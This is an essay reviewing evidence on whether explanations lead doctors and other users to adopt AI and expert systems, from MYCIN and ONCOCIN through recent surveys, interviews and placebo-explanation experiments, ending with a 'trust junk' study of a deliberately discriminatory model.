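MYCIN's advice was good enough to use. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a blinded test on ten difficult cases of meningitis, which a doctor unfamiliar with the program's methods picked from a county hospital's records. MYCIN worked from a written summary of each case, as did five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow in the field, a senior resident (a hospital doctor in training) and a medical student. Each had to choose a treatment without knowing which organism was responsible. The treatment the patient had received served as a tenth prescription for each case.

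Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 52 times out of 80, or 65%. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%. The actual treatments got 57.5% and the student 30%. MYCIN's drugs also covered the organism responsible in every case where there was a treatable one, while two of the Stanford specialists missed one each.

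The result shows that MYCIN was about as good as specialists on hard cases of one disease. It doesn't show that MYCIN was better than all of them, because there were only ten cases and MYCIN was only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. The raters often disagreed with each other, which helps explain why MYCIN scored only 65%. In one case, four of them would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The raters saw only prescriptions in a standard format, so persuasive explanations can't have raised MYCIN's score. Yu and colleagues left open whether practising doctors would accept the program.

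MYCIN was never tested on the wards. By late 1978 it had become a fixed program for demonstrations and student projects. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* attributes this partly to the state of the project. Two medical collaborators were leaving Stanford, MYCIN still needed more knowledge about other infections, and funding for that work was hard to get. The builders had also lost enthusiasm for trials because they had found flaws in MYCIN's design and preferred to work on them in a new system. They say they could still have tested the existing program in a clinic with relatively little extra effort, but decided against it because they expected doctors to find it unacceptable, for reasons they call "mundane".

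One reason was that doctors did not think they needed it. The builders had data showing that doctors could use help choosing antibiotics, but most doctors seemed quite satisfied with their own choices. Shortliffe and Clancey later advised more generally, in *Anticipating the Second Decade*, that figures showing poor performance across the profession will not necessarily convince individual doctors that they need help.

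The other main reason was that the system was laborious to use. A doctor thinking of prescribing an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. The builders considered linking the machines, but they lacked the resources, and their research computer was too unreliable for clinical service. When that computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour.

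Reading MYCIN's WHY and HOW explanations would have made the consultation longer. The explanations also could not keep the system's knowledge current, and within five years new antibiotics had made much of its advice out of date.

By its builders' account, nobody offered MYCIN to doctors for routine use, so doctors could neither adopt nor reject it, though it is often cited as a system they rejected. The builders did predict that doctors would refuse it. They knew the program and its users well, but they also wanted to move on to something else, and their prediction is weaker evidence than a failed trial would have been. Still, they had worked on explanations for years and believed in them, and even they did not think explanations would make up for the half hour a doctor would have to spend at a terminal.

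### What the builders changed in ONCOCIN

Their next system, ONCOCIN, helped doctors manage chemotherapy for cancer patients in experimental treatment plans. Design work began in July 1979, and the system went into limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. The builders chose this field largely because it suited the practical constraints that had kept MYCIN from succeeding. Each treatment plan already had detailed written instructions, which gave the builders much of the knowledge they needed in a structured form. Doctors also had to record each visit on a paper flow sheet, so a program could take over a job they already did by hand.

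Before settling the design, the team studied how information moved through the clinic and asked its doctors about computers. Programmers showed mock-ups to people with little computing experience and revised them until everyone was satisfied. The finished screen looked like the paper flow sheet. Doctors entered figures on a special 21-key pad, with the digits laid out as on a push-button telephone. MYCIN had controlled the order of its questions, but ONCOCIN let doctors fill in the form in any order and leave most of it blank. A session took five to seven minutes, and doctors could use the program alone after half an hour of training.

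ONCOCIN still gave explanations, but doctors did not have to type WHY to get them. One of the four areas of the screen showed a brief justification for whichever drug dose the doctor had selected with the cursor. The builders were still interested in explanations, but they now spent much of their effort on things MYCIN had lacked, such as speed and a place in the clinic's routine.

Doctors' complaints after the release led to more changes. At first the program annoyed them by interrupting whenever it needed a fact that was not on the usual form. The builders moved these questions to a later part of the flow sheet and made them optional. ONCOCIN also asked doctors to justify even small departures from its recommended dose, which they might have made just to suit the available pill sizes. The builders asked the cancer specialists on the team how much variation was insignificant for each drug,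 and the program stopped asking about changes within that range.

A small printer seems to have raised ONCOCIN's appeal more than any other addition. Some doctors had asked whether the program could write the progress note for each visit, which they otherwise had to dictate. According to the builders, adding this feature immediately made the system more desirable. It didn't improve the program's medical advice or its explanations, so comparing how many doctors used ONCOCIN before and after the printer arrived would have shown the value of not having to dictate notes.

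ONCOCIN's builders give no figures for how many doctors used it or how often they followed its advice. They describe its role in the clinic as limited, with few patients and treatment plans on the system. Comparing ONCOCIN with MYCIN also does not show what explanations contributed to adoption, because both programs could produce them and the two differed in subject, speed, screen and printed notes.

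### What doctors said they wanted

For most of a decade, the Stanford group had relied on intuition about what doctors wanted. A tutorial on medical computing in August 1980 gave it a chance to ask them. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for the tutorial and received the questionnaire about a month beforehand. The other 61 came from a mailing to 149 doctors who either taught at Stanford's medical school or were affiliated with it and practised nearby. Nearly half of the 146 had no experience with computers.

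One part of the questionnaire listed 15 demands a doctor might make of a program that gives clinical advice. Respondents rated each on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2). Teach and Shortliffe also report answers from 29 non-physicians at the tutorial who worked in medical research or medical computing.

| The program should ... | Physicians' average | Non-physicians' average |
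|---|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 | 1.78 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 | 1.52 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 | 1.48 |
| Make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 | 1.11 |
| Learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 | 1.41 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 | 0.93 |
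| Not reduce the need for specialists | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 | 1.19 |
| Respond to voice commands, with no typing | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Not reduce the need for paraprofessionals | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Greatly reduce what physicians must learn and remember | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | −0.26 |
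| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 | 0.00 |

Explanation came first in both groups, and the physicians' answers varied less on it than on any other demand. This is solid evidence that the doctors in this sample said they wanted explanations.

The bottom of the table doesn't show that doctors cared more about reasons than about accuracy, because the two statements about accuracy require perfection, which no doctor achieves. None of the 15 statements describes a program that is right as often as a specialist, so the survey can't show how much accuracy doctors would have given up for explanations. Teach and Shortliffe nevertheless write that doctors will clearly reject a program that gives its advice dogmatically, however accurate its diagnoses. Their respondents were never given such a program to accept or reject.

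The ranking also doesn't match what happened to MYCIN very well. Physicians placed "little effort to learn or use" ninth, with an average of 0.35, although effort was one of the main reasons the builders kept MYCIN out of the clinic. Availability, which MYCIN also lacked, came second. The questionnaire also asked about 17 possible effects of such programs, most of them harmful, and physicians thought it least likely that the programs would waste their time. They may have been imagining something much faster than MYCIN. People may also underrate the nuisance of a tool when they are only filling in a form about it.

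Teach and Shortliffe also asked the physicians which of eight uses of computers they would accept, from keeping medical records to standing in for doctors in areas with too few. On average, the physicians accepted 5.5 of the eight, and more than 80% supported each of the five major ones. They were more willing to accept programs that would help them than programs that would take over their traditional work. Surgeons accepted 4.35 uses on average, compared with 6.03 among physicians in fields such as internal medicine and paediatrics. Neither experience with computers nor private practice made a significant difference. Teach and Shortliffe call this scale "Acceptance", but it measures approval of an idea, which is closer to intention to use than to adoption.

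Physicians who made stronger demands tended to accept slightly more uses, with a correlation of about 0.27. Only half of those who attended the tutorial filled in the questionnaire again, but their average demand rose from 0.44 to 0.72, while the number of uses they accepted hardly changed, from 5.8 to 6.0. If the demand for explanations had been a reason to refuse, they should have accepted fewer uses after the tutorial.

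The sample was far from representative. More than half of it had chosen to attend a course on medical computing, and 59% of the doctors in the mailing did not reply. Almost everyone worked at Stanford or had a connection with it. Physicians in private practice had lower hopes for these programs than academics did, and Teach and Shortliffe point out that most of the country's doctors were in private practice. They say in a footnote that they can't generalise with certainty to the whole profession, yet they see no reason to expect a markedly different result from a national survey. They also took the survey's statements from issues medical computing experts were already discussing, so doctors could only rank the builders' ideas rather than list their own.

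The builders took the survey as confirmation of their intuition and as a reason to continue research on explanations. It confirmed that doctors shared the intuition but left open whether they would act on it, as do present-day surveys with similar questions.

### Which explanations changed auditors' minds

Ye and Johnson (1995) wrote in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert-Systems Advice* that there was still little evidence that explanations made people more confident in an expert system or more likely to accept its recommendations. MYCIN had first displayed a rule in English 22 years earlier.

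Ye and Johnson compared three types of explanation. A rule trace shows the steps that led to the conclusion, as WHY and HOW did. A justification gives the reason for a step, for example that two drugs reinforce each other. A strategy explanation describes the program's overall plan, such as narrowing down the family of bacteria before trying to identify the organism.

Ye and Johnson had twenty practising auditors evaluate an expert system's output in a laboratory. They found that explanations could make the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and that justification was the most effective type of explanation for changing their attitudes to the system. This fits Wallis and Shortliffe's earlier complaint about MYCIN. Experts who see only a rule learn what the program did but have to supply the medical or financial reason themselves.

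This result could lend the original story some support, since MYCIN may have failed partly because it offered traces when doctors wanted justifications. But a better justification for combining two drugs would not have shortened the queue for the computer or filled in the laboratory results.

The study involved only twenty auditors, and they were changing their minds about conclusions, which is much less than adopting a system. Ye and Johnson expect the finding to apply in other fields where decisions rest on judgement, the consequences are serious, and nobody can readily check whether a decision was right. Medicine often fits that description. But those are also the conditions in which it is hardest to tell whether people are right to become more willing to agree.

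### Was the lack of explanations the obstacle?

The story that Hoffman and colleagues tell matches what doctors said fairly well, but there is very little evidence that it explains why doctors did not use early expert systems. MYCIN gave specialist-level advice and faithful explanations, and it still was not used on the wards. Explanations were therefore not enough to bring adoption, at least for a program that took so long to use, though they may still have been necessary. Doctors might have refused a version of ONCOCIN that gave doses without reasons, but its builders do not report trying one.

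*Why doctors don't use computers*, a study of practising physicians, residents and medical students, found that attitudes significantly affected how much physicians used a hospital information system. The doubts it reports concern doctors' traditional role, the organisation of their practices, privacy, and legal and ethical problems. The system stored and delivered information but did not give advice as MYCIN did, so its users had less reason to ask for explanations. Even so, a longer explanation of a diagnosis would do little to settle these doubts.

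MYCIN's builders treated adoption as the fourth of seven steps in evaluating a medical program. Shortliffe and Davis first proposed the steps in 1975, and Shortliffe and Clancey later set them out again. Developers should show, in order, that doctors need the program, that it performs as well as an expert, and that doctors can use it easily, which includes getting the information they need about its reasoning. At the fourth step, doctors must come back to the program even when its use is entirely optional. Developers must then show that the program changes how doctors treat patients, that the patients benefit, and that the benefit is worth the cost. Shortliffe and Clancey knew of no medical program that had rigorously passed all seven steps. Most had been through only the second, at which Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN.

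## What surveys and interviews say users need

The physicians who answered Teach and Shortliffe's 1981 survey wanted explanations more than anything else on the list. Researchers now ask doctors, nurses, medical students and patients similar questions and get much the same answer. Many of these surveys draw on a theory from the 1980s about why people use software at work.

### The technology acceptance model

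The theory comes from Fred Davis's *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989). In this model, two beliefs predict whether someone intends to use a system, and that intention leads to use. Perceived usefulness is the belief that the system would improve the person's work performance. Perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would take no effort. A researcher studying the antibiotic program would ask doctors how much they agree with statements such as "this program would improve my prescribing" and "I would find it easy to use", and then whether they intend to use it.

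In two studies, Davis found that ease of use correlated with current use (0.45) and future use (0.59), but usefulness correlated more strongly with both. Davis also suggested that ease of use may increase use mainly by making a system seem more useful.

The model does not include explanations as a separate factor, so researchers who apply it to explainable AI have to assume that explanations affect adoption through these beliefs. The effects could conflict, since a list of the laboratory results behind a recommendation might make the antibiotic program seem more useful to a doctor but also harder to use.

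Intention is weak evidence of adoption, because stating an intention commits respondents to nothing and they may, perhaps like Teach and Shortliffe's physicians, imagine a more convenient system than the real one. The "use" measured in this research is also often self-reported. *Technology Acceptance Model* explains that the early studies measured intention by asking people to predict their own future use, and acceptance by asking them about their current use. *Technology acceptance* (Yousafzai, Foxall and Pallister, 2007), a meta-analysis of research on the model, found that most studies still related intention to self-reported use, and questioned whether this was justified. If both answers come from the same questionnaire, people who tend to agree with statements will score high on both, which produces a correlation regardless of what they later do.

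### Two surveys about systems nobody had tried

Alamoudi and Solaiman (2026), in *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews*, surveyed 60 people about a proposed program that would class patients' online reviews of doctors and hospitals as positive or negative and explain why. About 84% of respondents thought it important to understand the reasons for a classification, and about 82% said explanations would increase their trust. However, 85% had never used a similar system, so most were predicting their reaction to something unfamiliar. They were also an unusual group, since 95% had a university degree and 70% reported at least intermediate knowledge of AI.

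The same people emphasized explanations much less when they answered in their own words. Asked what would attract them to the program, 18 mentioned ease of use, 10 accuracy, and only 8 explanations or transparency. Asked what would put them off, 18 mentioned inaccuracy and 17 complexity. Only 4 raised a problem with explanations or transparency, and part of their worry was that the explanations would be too technical. People don't usually list everything they care about in an open answer, so these counts probably understate demand for explanations. Still, many people seem to want explanations when a researcher brings them up but think first about accuracy and ease of use.

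The survey answers give some support to Hoffman and colleagues' remark that many users may be content with shallow explanations. Five respondents objected to long analyses or too much text. Alamoudi and Solaiman recommend a short explanation in plain language, with more detail for those who ask for it. One of the five AI specialists they interviewed warned that an explanation should reflect what the model does and "not just seem to be right to humans". The survey respondents could not judge whether an explanation did this, because the program they were asked about was imaginary.

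The evidence is even weaker in *How Can Explainable AI Improve Trust and Transparency in Medical Diagnosis Systems* (Seitenov, Bekbussinova and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 students of medicine, dentistry and pharmacy. On a five-point scale, the students' average agreement that they trust AI more with explanations was 4.47, and their average willingness to use explainable AI was 4.07. The researchers did not show them a working system. They also did not ask how willing the students would be to use AI without explanations, so the 4.07 has no baseline. Seitenov and colleagues still conclude that explainability is necessary for AI to succeed in healthcare, though they concede that people's answers may not match their behaviour.

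Their figures also contain an error. They report that 24 of the 30 students gave the top mark to the statement that explanations help them understand, that nobody gave it less than 3, and that the average was 4.07. But 24 top marks and no mark below 3 would put the average at 4.6 or higher.

Surveys like these can show what kinds of information people ask for, provided the respondents resemble the eventual users, but not whether having that information would change anyone's use of a system, because the researchers didn't provide it.

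### What clinicians ask for in interviews

Interviews let people explain more fully what they want. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands for about half an hour each and showed them three kinds of explanation for a made-up example. The first was feature importance scores, which show how much each fact about a patient raised or lowered the prediction. The second was a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change in those facts that would have changed the prediction. The third was a set of short rules from a model simple enough to follow directly.

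The clinicians tended to prefer the feature importance scores because they could take them in at a glance. These scores are near the bottom of the seven-level scale in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, well below decision rules. But some clinicians also found the scores too simple to believe. They thought rules were more believable and better for understanding a prediction, though two worried that a long list of rules would be too complicated to use on the spot. So people may prefer a quick explanation without being satisfied by it.

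The clinicians asked how certain the model was, and about half wanted background such as which data the developers had used to train it and how they had validated it. Much of what they wanted, then, was not an explanation of a particular prediction. A third said trust comes automatically once a device has been tested, certified and approved, as it does with laboratory equipment whose workings they don't know. A regulator's approval might do more than any explanation to get these clinicians to adopt a model. One interviewee separated trust from responsibility, asking how a doctor could feel comfortable taking responsibility for a decision that was not their own thought.

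Röber and colleagues warn that clinicians interested in the subject were probably more likely to agree to an interview. The clinicians were also judging a toy example, with no patient waiting.

### Clinicians with a working tool

Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a tool for clinicians who screen infants for cerebral palsy, a movement disorder. The tool estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, as a percentage, from a three-minute video. The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the tool, but the clinicians could not say, even when shown mock-ups. The team then showed them predictions without explanations to see what they would ask.

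The model predicted a risk of 1% for the first infant. The clinicians agreed and showed little interest. It also predicted 1% for the second, but this time they were slightly worried about the child. One of them, whom the study calls Hanne, asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video, to find out if they were thinking alike.

The developers also watched three clinicians settle a disagreement about another infant. One of them replayed a ten-second clip, with little explanation, until the others saw what she saw. This gave the developers the idea of a graph showing the predicted risk for each five seconds of video. When the model gave the third infant a risk of 8%, the clinicians used the graph to find the highest-risk part and watched it again. They noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence if there are no other signs.

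For the eighth infant, the model predicted a risk of 76%, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne wondered what she had missed, watched the video again and reassessed the child's movements. The clinicians still saw no clear signs but decided to monitor the child more closely.

The graph is a shallow explanation, since it shows where in the video the predicted risk was high but not why. Yet the clinicians could check it against their own judgement, and they seemed to want that more than an explanation of how the model worked. This surprised the developers, who had wanted to know which patterns the model used and had assumed that the clinicians would too. The case supports the argument that a shallow explanation can be good if it serves its user.

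The graph could also mislead. Hanne said she could now compare what she saw with what the model saw, but the graph did not show that the model had responded to the fist. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians may project their own reasoning onto the system and then trust it too much.

The study involved three clinicians and nine infants, and the team did not compare the graph with a technical explanation in those nine cases. The clinicians saw each prediction only after they had decided on further treatment, so the study couldn't show whether they would rely on the tool to decide. They also didn't have to choose whether to adopt it. Two of the paper's four authors also took part in the project, and one of them may profit if the tool is sold.

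*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) studied clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics, who valued the tool's explanations more than its predictions. In the interaction logs, however, junior clinicians explored the tool significantly less than senior ones. Usable recordings came from only nine seniors and three juniors, so this is at most a hint that clinicians who value explanations may differ a good deal in how much they use them.

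### What nurses said and what they accepted

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), participants both gave their opinions of explanations and acted on advice with and without them. Twelve ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses at a hospital tried a prototype that forecast how many staff a ward would need and suggested changes to its shift plan, such as giving a named nurse a day off. Each judged six suggestions with explanations and six without, in random order. The explanations were shallow, consisting of short phrases such as "reduction of overstaffing", but they were faithful because each named the problem that the change reduced most.

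Eleven of the 16 participants found the explanations meaningful and useful, and five said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Three never noticed them. On average, participants accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, a difference well within chance. They were about equally confident in their decisions with or without explanations. A study this small could have missed a modest effect, but its results show no sign of the greater willingness that some participants described.

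The questionnaires in the same study show why correlations between survey answers can mislead. Participants who rated the system's explainability highly also tended to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.71, but adding explanations to the advice did not significantly raise either rating. The correlation may only reflect that people who liked the system rated it highly on everything. The same could be true of the students surveyed by Seitenov and colleagues, among whom those who said they understood explainable AI better also reported more trust in AI.

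Participants wearing eye-tracking glasses spent about 24% of their viewing time on the advice when it came with explanations and 19% when it did not. The share they spent on the shift plan was 65% with explanations and 73% without. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that participants treated the explanations as reassurance and checked the plan less, as they might with a placebo explanation. But the explanations also added text to read, which would shift attention towards the advice even if participants read critically.

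The study also tested an indication of how certain a prediction is, which clinicians had asked Röber and colleagues for. The prototype showed this as a shaded band around the forecast, with a wider band meaning more uncertainty. Many participants misread it, looking for the band's highest point instead of its widest. Their average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but here it came with widespread confusion. A different display might have worked better. Designers who know what information users want still have to work out how to present it so that people can use it.

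### How seldom researchers record use

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from real AI models. About 30 of the studies measured trust, 15 measured intention to use and 11 measured satisfaction. Only two covered reliance, which the review defines as willingness to give the system control of a task. One used a questionnaire and the other drew on users' comments. The review's list of properties does not include actual use over time.

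Six studies came closer to measuring behaviour by recording how much people changed their own predictions after seeing an explanation, which shows how far they accepted advice. But most of the 82 studies tested a prototype on a single occasion, so participants had no chance to adopt it. Many studies were also very small. Of the 41 that used only quantitative methods, 21 had 16 participants or fewer.

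Even for AI systems already in hospitals, records of use are hard to find. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that 48% of clinicians across 109 countries say they use AI in their work, but this figure is also self-reported. Electronic patient records log who opened what and when, but they don't capture the use of AI models, and no standard for recording it is widely adopted. The paper proposes a common format for logging each use and linking it to the patient's outcome. Such a log could show how often doctors consulted the antibiotic program, but not whether they did so because of its explanations.

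## Experiments with empty explanations and trust labels

If many users are content with shallow explanations, some may be content with explanations that contain no information. Researchers can test this by giving one group a real reason, another an empty one, and a third none. The best-known experiment of this kind took place at a photocopier, about forty years before researchers tried it with AI.

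### An empty reason at the photocopier

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, doubted that people pay much attention to the content of what others say to them in everyday life. Their first experiment involved 120 adults who came to use a copying machine at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. Just before each person put money in the machine, an experimenter asked to use it first, saying they had 5 or 20 pages to copy. The experimenter gave some people no reason, others an empty reason ("because I have to make copies"), and others a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). Langer and colleagues counted the favour as small if the other person had more pages than the experimenter, and large if that person had fewer.

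| People who let the experimenter go first | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a habit, or "script", of agreeing to a favour when given any reason. For large favours, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. They took this as a sign that people start to listen when agreeing would inconvenience them. The real reason still seemed to help, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

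By this standard, adopting the antibiotic program is a very large favour. If the theory is right, an empty explanation should do little to get it adopted. It might have more influence on a busy doctor who takes a few seconds to accept or reject a single recommendation.

However, the photocopier study had few participants. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, combined the two sizes of favour and found that 50% of people agreed after an empty reason and 37.5% after none. The standard error of that 12.5-point difference, which indicates how far chance typically moves it, is about 11 points. For small favours alone, the difference is 33 points with a standard error of 14. This is stronger evidence, and Langer and colleagues had predicted the effect, but it comes from only 30 people. The evidence that an empty reason works for small favours and not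 for large ones is weaker, because it rests on comparing a difference of 33 points with a difference of zero, and that comparison has a standard error of 19 points. People asked for a small favour also had more to copy than people asked for a large one, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In a second experiment, Langer and colleagues posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 physicians from the Manhattan telephone directory, with a covering letter in either a familiar or an unfamiliar form. Eleven of the 20 physicians who got the familiar letter returned the questionnaire, compared with 6 of the 19 who got the unfamiliar one. Among people picked at random from the directory, the unfamiliar letter drew more replies (7 of 19, compared with 4 of 20). Langer and colleagues suggested that these people were used to a different kind of letter. That may be true, but they proposed it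 after seeing the result, so it is weak support for their theory.

Later accounts exaggerated the photocopier result. Gelman quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's summary that people accepted almost any statement with the general form of an explanation. But when the favour was large, three-quarters of the people given the empty reason refused.

Attempts to reproduce the effect have had little success. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984), experimenters made similar requests at copying machines. In a study of 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they must have been paying attention to the reason. Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, also did not reproduce the original result. Folkes used different wording, so these were only partial replications. According to Gelman, Langer and colleagues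 replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the popular one.

Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, studied 280 young people who had agreed to receive daily text reminders to wear an activity monitor. Some reminders included a nearly empty reason, such as "because your participation is precious". The reasons made no reliable difference to how long people wore the monitor, according to a summary by Irrational Labs, a behavioural-science consultancy. But wearing a device all week is more trouble than waiting for someone to copy five pages, so Langer and colleagues could count it as a large favour.

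### Placebo and bogus explanations from AI systems

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) adapted the photocopier experiment to a phone app that recommends meals. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used a mock-up of the app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw placebo explanations and ten saw real ones. In the real version, the app explained that it needed the mother's age, weight and height to calculate figures such as her minimum calorie intake. In the placebo version, it asked for the same details "because the algorithm takes them into account".

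Of the 10 people without explanations, 2 agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 of the 10 with placebo explanations and all 10 with real ones. Eight people in the placebo group agreed that the explanations had made it easier to understand how the algorithm worked, although the explanations contained no information about how it worked.

Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small. On the trust question, the gap between no explanation and a placebo is unlikely to be due to chance. It is much less certain that placebo explanations worked as well as real ones. Six people with real explanations strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the placebo group, and groups of ten are too small to show whether that difference is due to chance.

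The app also recommended a salad for lunch, even though the mother disliked it. Four people with placebo explanations and four with real ones followed this advice, but nobody without explanations did. However, the placebo text was not quite empty, because it contained a reason to choose the salad, the promise that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation". The reason given for this promise was circular (the algorithm had calculated the recommendation), but the four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother.

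A placebo explanation had no visible effect on teenagers. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert studied 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 who used Wiski, an online platform that recommends maths exercises. One group read a placebo explanation, that Wiski's algorithm had calculated the recommendation. A second group read that the exercise matched their level and saw an estimate of how many attempts they would need, with a chart of how many their peers had needed. A third group saw only the recommendation. The pupils solved five exercises, looking at a recommendation after each, and then filled in a questionnaire.

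The placebo group's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the group without explanations on any measure. Pupils given real explanations scored higher than both other groups on a trust measure that combined several kinds of question. It included how transparent the platform seemed, which a real explanation should improve almost by definition, but these pupils also rated the platform as more competent. Real explanations did not significantly increase pupils' trust in the recommendations when Ooge and colleagues asked about it directly, or their intention to return to the platform, the measure closest to adoption. One pupil given a real explanation admitted to not really having read it.

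Ooge and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which placebo explanations made an image-recognition system seem less accurate. Empty explanations may therefore do harm, perhaps by drawing attention to the lack of real ones.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested what they call bogus explanations, which are detailed and plausible but unrelated to how the AI reached its answer. Eighty people read the lyrics and heard 20 seconds of each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, and guessed whether each song had come first or last. They then saw predictions presented as an AI's and could change their answers. There was no AI, and the software chose predictions that were right half the time and contradicted about half of each person's guesses. Forty participants also received explanations, which ChatGPT had written around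 a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

Seven of the 40 people with bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 without, a difference well within chance. On average, people in both groups switched in about 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Before any explanations appeared, the people who would later see them had guessed 70% of the songs correctly and the others 63%, so the explanation group had more reason to stick to their own answers. The experiment gives no sign that bogus explanations persuaded people to follow the AI, but it doesn't establish that they discouraged anyone.

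Among the 31 people who also filled in a trust questionnaire, those who had seen bogus explanations expressed slightly more trust, with a median score of −0.22 compared with −0.55 for the others, on a scale from −2 to 2. Like the difference in switching, this could be due to chance. Spillner and colleagues had told participants that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics, but nobody pointed out that some of the explanations praised the singer's delivery.

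### Why the results differ

Chance could explain much of the disagreement. With about a dozen people in each group, as in the study of pupils, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of more than one standard deviation, an unusually large effect for a sentence of text. Even with 40 people in each group, the Eurovision experiment could reliably detect an effect only if the explanations raised the share of people who ever switched from 25% to about 55%.

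The empty texts also differed. The diet app's text included a promise of better results, while the pupils read nearly the same circular sentence after each of five exercises, so they had five chances to notice that it was uninformative.

Another likely reason is that people in some of the experiments could judge the answers for themselves. The participants planning a diet couldn't check which lunch would lead to the most weight loss, so they had to rely mostly on the text. The pupils could tell whether an exercise was too hard for them. The people judging songs had an opinion about each one and gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Spillner and colleagues suspect that committing to an answer first made them reluctant to change it.

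If this pattern is general, an empty explanation of the antibiotic program should have less influence on an experienced doctor, who can compare each recommendation with their own choice, than on a hospital manager who decides whether to license the program after reading a brochure. But the pattern comes from three small experiments that differ in many other ways, so it is only a hypothesis.

The photocopier results suggest that empty explanations stop working when more is at stake, but none of the three experiments tested this. Eiband and colleagues deliberately chose a low-risk app to match the small favour at the photocopier, and they proposed medical systems as a next step. Experiments in which people can lose money come closer to such a test.

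Eiband and colleagues also recommend that researchers compare real explanations with both placebo explanations and no explanation. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, the random highlights served as the placebo.

### Padding an explanation with irrelevant facts

An explanation can be long and accurate without being useful. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately discriminatory model that predicts who will pass the bar exam, which American law graduates take to practise as lawyers. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was still right 93.7% of the time, because most candidates in the data had passed. A model that predicted a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time.

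Eighty-three people each reviewed eight candidates, along with the model's predictions, and judged whether each would pass. Correll and colleagues randomly assigned them to see one of three amounts of information:

- The first group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model.
- The second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy.
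- The third group saw all of this, plus charts of how the candidate compared with others and short profiles of similar candidates.

All the information was correct, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender. The charts covered every feature in the data, including grades and test scores, which implied that the model used them all.

The third group, which saw the most padded explanation, agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They also reported more trust in the model than the first group did, and more satisfaction with the explanation than either of the others. Correll and colleagues based their satisfaction questions on the questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues, which was designed to help researchers evaluate explanations.

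The effect on perceived fairness was less clear. Of four questions about fairness, only the one about race showed a significant difference. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated the model's racial fairness 3.9 on average, and the other two groups rated it 4.8. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the first group raised a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. No participant fully worked out what the model was doing.

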